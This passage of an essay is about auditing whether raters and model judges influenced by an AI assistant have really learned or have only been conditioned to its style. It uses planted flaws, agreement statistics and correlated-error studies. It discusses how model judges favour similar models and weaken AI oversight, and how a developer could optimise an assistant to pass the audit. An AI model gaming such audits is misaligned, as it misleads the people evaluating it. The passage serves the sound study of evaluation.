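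Finally, the raters can stop using the assistant for two months and take the tests again. If an improvement disappears, it depended on recent use. Conditioned liking may also weaken, as it did in experiments where people later saw an item without the pleasant thing it had been paired with. But a change in the ratings alone would be hard to interpret, because skills can also fade and conditioned liking can last, so the company should also check whether raters can still find faults.

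### Planted flaws

A flaw that the experimenter has put into an essay is an outside criterion, like the key in Hume's cask. The experimenter might reverse a conclusion, make a pronoun refer to the wrong person or delete a necessary step from the argument. The assistant can teach raters to admire its endings, but this doesn't affect which version of the essay lacks the step.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and asked AI systems to review them. The first set of errors was too easy to catch, so he made some harder ones by deleting information. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. For example, he deleted one paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system flagged the gap. An assistant that always sounds complete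 might make human readers less alert to gaps as well, so an audit should include omissions.

Litvak didn't measure false alarms. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, and some may have been about things that were not wrong. *EngTrace* (2025), a test of engineering reasoning, checks for false alarms by showing the judge both a flawed copy and an untouched copy of the same step. The judge gets credit only if it flags the flawed copy and not the untouched one. By this standard, none of four model judges caught more than about a third of 60 conceptual errors.

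The inserted flaws also need checking. For *Tampered ML* (2026), reviewers compared an original experiment with an altered one and chose the sounder design. They learned what the flaw was only after choosing, and then said whether it was real and consequential. Clumsy editing can also give a flaw away. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), human raters thought that 34 per cent of a sample of contradictions inserted by a language model didn't follow coherently from the surrounding sentences. A rater could mark down an essay for a clumsy join without noticing the contradiction.

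The instructions also affect how many flaws a rater reports. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in computer science papers. Two older open-weight models caught 12.1 per cent of them when asked for an ordinary review, and 22.2 per cent when told to cross-check the paper's claims. An auditor of taste should first ask only for scores, to find out whether the flaw affects the verdict. In a later session, the auditor can ask raters to look for flaws, to see whether those whose scores didn't reflect the flaw could have found it.

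With these tests, the company can make a more modest argument:

1. After using the assistant, the raters mark down flawed essays more reliably than they did before, and more reliably than people who started later.
2. The improvement also appears in writing from outside the system and in essays with the style swapped, and it lasts after a break.
3. Liking for the assistant's output would be unlikely to produce these results.
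4. So the raters have probably learned to judge this kind of flaw better.

The conclusion applies only to the kinds of flaw included in the test. For example, a rater who has become good at catching contradictions might still know little about metaphor.

### When agreement rises only inside the group

Suppose the company measures agreement before its raters start using the assistant and again a year later. The average correlation between two raters has risen from 0.35 to 0.60, but the correlation between a rater and an outside expert is still 0.35. The correlation between two outside experts is also 0.35.

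On one reading, the raters have learned to see something in the essays that the outsiders miss. On the other, they have all been drawn towards the same style. We can rule out a third explanation, that they have simply become more consistent. If 60 per cent of the variation in a rater's scores now came from preferences shared with the outsiders, the correlation between a rater and an outsider would be

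√(0.60 × 0.35) ≈ 0.46

It has stayed at 0.35, so those preferences still account for only 35 per cent of the variation. Another 25 per cent now comes from something that only the raters share. The remaining 40 per cent, down from 65 per cent, is personal taste and accident.

The right response for the company depends on what that 25 per cent is. Suppose the company averages the scores of nine raters. Before they used the assistant, the average would have correlated at 0.91 with the preferences that raters and outsiders share. Now it would correlate at only 0.74, although the raters agree much more. If the 25 per cent is only a liking for the assistant's style, the panel has become a worse guide to good writing. If it is real merit that outsiders overlook, the panel's average now correlates at 0.96 with merit as the raters perceive it, and the company should keep them.

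To tell the readings apart, the company could give raters and outsiders pairs of essays that differ only in a planted flaw and, in some pairs, in style. The table uses invented results to show the percentage of pairs in which judges score the sound essay higher.

| Style of the essays | Raters before | Raters after, if they have learned | Raters after, if conditioned | Outside experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
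| Both plain | 62% | 80% | 62% | 62% |
| Only the flawed essay in the assistant's style | 61% | 79% | 42% | 63% |
| Only the sound essay in the assistant's style | 62% | 80% | 81% | 60% |

Raters who have learned do better regardless of which essay has the assistant's style. Conditioned raters do better only when the sound essay has that style, and they do worse than chance when the flawed essay has it. The company has to report the last two rows separately, because their average for conditioned raters is 61.5 per cent, which looks like no change.

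Real results could be mixed. Raters who scored 80, 65 and 92 per cent in the three rows would have become better at judging flaws and also fonder of the style. The test would need a reasonable number of pairs, because for a single rater judging 60 pairs in each row, a rise from 62 to 80 per cent is only just large enough to distinguish from chance.

Even if the raters have improved, their new agreement might come from something else. The company should look at the essays on which raters and outsiders disagree most. If the raters have noticed real faults, they should be able to point them out, and outsiders should often change their scores once they see them. Some outsiders might just defer to whoever is explaining, so the company should also describe a few faults that don't exist. If outsiders lower their scores for those too, their changed scores are little evidence that the raters' faults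 are real.

Tests with planted flaws can't settle every case, because raters may have learned to appreciate a merit, such as subtle irony, that nobody knows how to add in measured amounts. If raters get no better at detecting the flaws, conditioning is more likely but not proven.

### Model judges

Many developers now use model judges to do what these raters do. Such judges are often shaped by AI too, because developers may train them on other models' writing or verdicts. In some ways they are easier to audit than people. The developer can keep an exact copy from before the training and test it again at any time, and if the model keeps no record of earlier sessions, memory of its first verdict on an essay can't affect its second. But a company that rents a model may not be able to keep or retest a fixed version, since some providers, as Litvak notes, update a model without changing its name.

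The comparison with people is most misleading on stability. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open-weight models three times each on the same material with the same instructions. They measured each model's agreement with itself on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The models scored 0.33, 0.63 and 0.79 when deciding whether a summary was faithful to an article, and 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56 when choosing the better of two conversations. Even the most consistent model, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict on the conversations all three times in only 61 per cent of cases.

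A developer can remove this variation with a setting that turns off the randomness in how models normally choose each word. But Haldar and Hockenmaier found that doing so made verdicts on summaries slightly less accurate.

| Model | Single run | Majority of three runs | Random choice switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

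Repeating every verdict is difficult for a person, but a model may do it only because random choice is switched off, so its stability is weak evidence of good judgment. Switching off random choice doesn't remove bias either. When Haverals and Martin repeated one of their label experiments with this setting, the models still favoured the human label.

Repeated verdicts can also make evidence look stronger than it is. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), researchers asked a language model to find planted flaws in 24 medical prediction models, three times each. It succeeded in 69 of 72 runs. But the three runs on each model always agreed, and all three failures involved the same flaw, so the researchers counted 24 results instead of 72.

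A better test of a model's stability changes something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of two essays or how the model is asked to judge them. *TrustJudge* (2025) found that model judges could give one answer a higher score and then prefer the other in a direct comparison. They could also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Scores may also discriminate poorly. According to *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), model judges' ratings cluster near the top of the scale, which makes it hard to tell good answers from mediocre ones.

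Alharbi found that changing authors' affiliations from prestigious universities to obscure ones made no difference to the models' scores. But the models also barely distinguished between strong and weak papers. They gave every group of papers an average of between 7.0 and 8.1 out of ten, while human reviewers' averages ranged from 3.4 for clear rejections to 6.8 for clear acceptances. When a model gives nearly every paper the same score, a prestigious affiliation has little room to change it.

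Agreement between models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

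We can estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ,

effective number of judges = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models that judged whether one sentence followed from another, so their nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When the models were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, measured against the majority answer of 100 people. Rewording the instructions hardly changed the effective number of votes, and asking the models to reason step by step lowered it. On an ambiguous question, the models' shared answer might be defensible even if it differed from the majority's. But even when at least 80 of the 100 people agreed, the effective number was only 2.7.

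More capable models still make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three companies. Each model chose the better of two answers 91 to 93 per cent of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together gave about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Adding weaker models made panels more independent, but the best mixed panel was slightly less accurate than these three, at 91.5 per cent compared with 93.3.

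Low correlation between judges isn't always reassuring either. When Hossain and colleagues simulated a bias that affected only some of the judges on a panel, the average correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07 while the panel's majority verdicts became less reliable. They recommend checking judges against a small set of trusted examples, about 100 in their tests. For essays, auditors could create such examples by planting flaws in the text.

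Shared errors can also make a judge favour models that resemble it. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models mark the answers of 39 others without an answer key. They measured similarity by how much more two models' answers agreed than their accuracy would predict. Similarity to the judge correlated with the judge's marks at 0.84 on average. More accurate models are also more similar to a capable judge, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, one Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model right 71 per cent of the time and a larger Llama model right 67 per cent of the time, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions.

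This can happen without any preference for a familiar style. A judge that has learned a wrong answer will mark it as right whichever model gives it, and similar models give the same wrong answers more often. The company's raters could have the same problem if the assistant had taught them all a false rule of grammar. Using another company's model as the judge reduces the risk only if the two models make different mistakes.

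### Objections to the audit

If a rater needs six minutes for each pair of essays, 60 pairs take six hours, and testing all 40 raters before and after would take 480 hours. The company could instead test ten raters chosen at random, which would take 120 hours and still show whether raters in general had changed. Model judges are cheap to test. Litvak paid about 30 cents per paper to test GPT-5.5. Most of the cost is in making good flaws and having people check them, but the company can reuse the flaws for many judges.

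A shortage of outsiders is harder to fix. Experts who have never used an AI assistant will become rarer, and those who remain may differ from other experts in age, occupation or attitude to technology. They may also have read a lot of AI prose without knowing it. The company can partly make up for the shortage by using scores that its raters gave before they used the assistant. It can also compare people who use different assistants. If the two groups agree about the merits of an essay, neither assistant's style alone can explain the agreement. But this works less well if the two assistants write alike, as models with such similar errors may.

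A developer could also end up optimising for the audit. If it keeps only versions of the assistant whose raters do well on planted contradictions, it may get an assistant that teaches people to catch contradictions and nothing else. Litvak accepts that publishing his set of errors ended its usefulness, but argues that anyone can repeat the exercise with ten new papers. New papers wouldn't help if they contained the same kinds of error, so the auditors should keep some kinds of flaw secret from the developer and never use them to choose between versions.

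The outsiders may also be wrong, because an expert who has never used the assistant might dislike its style merely for being new, as critics have often disliked new styles in painting and music. The company can check this by giving the outsiders the same tests, including essays with the style swapped. If they give an essay a 7 in a plain style and a 6 when the same content appears in the assistant's style, some of their disagreement with the raters comes from prejudice against that style. The raters could still be wrong, since they may give the version in the assistant's style an 8 for an equally poor reason.
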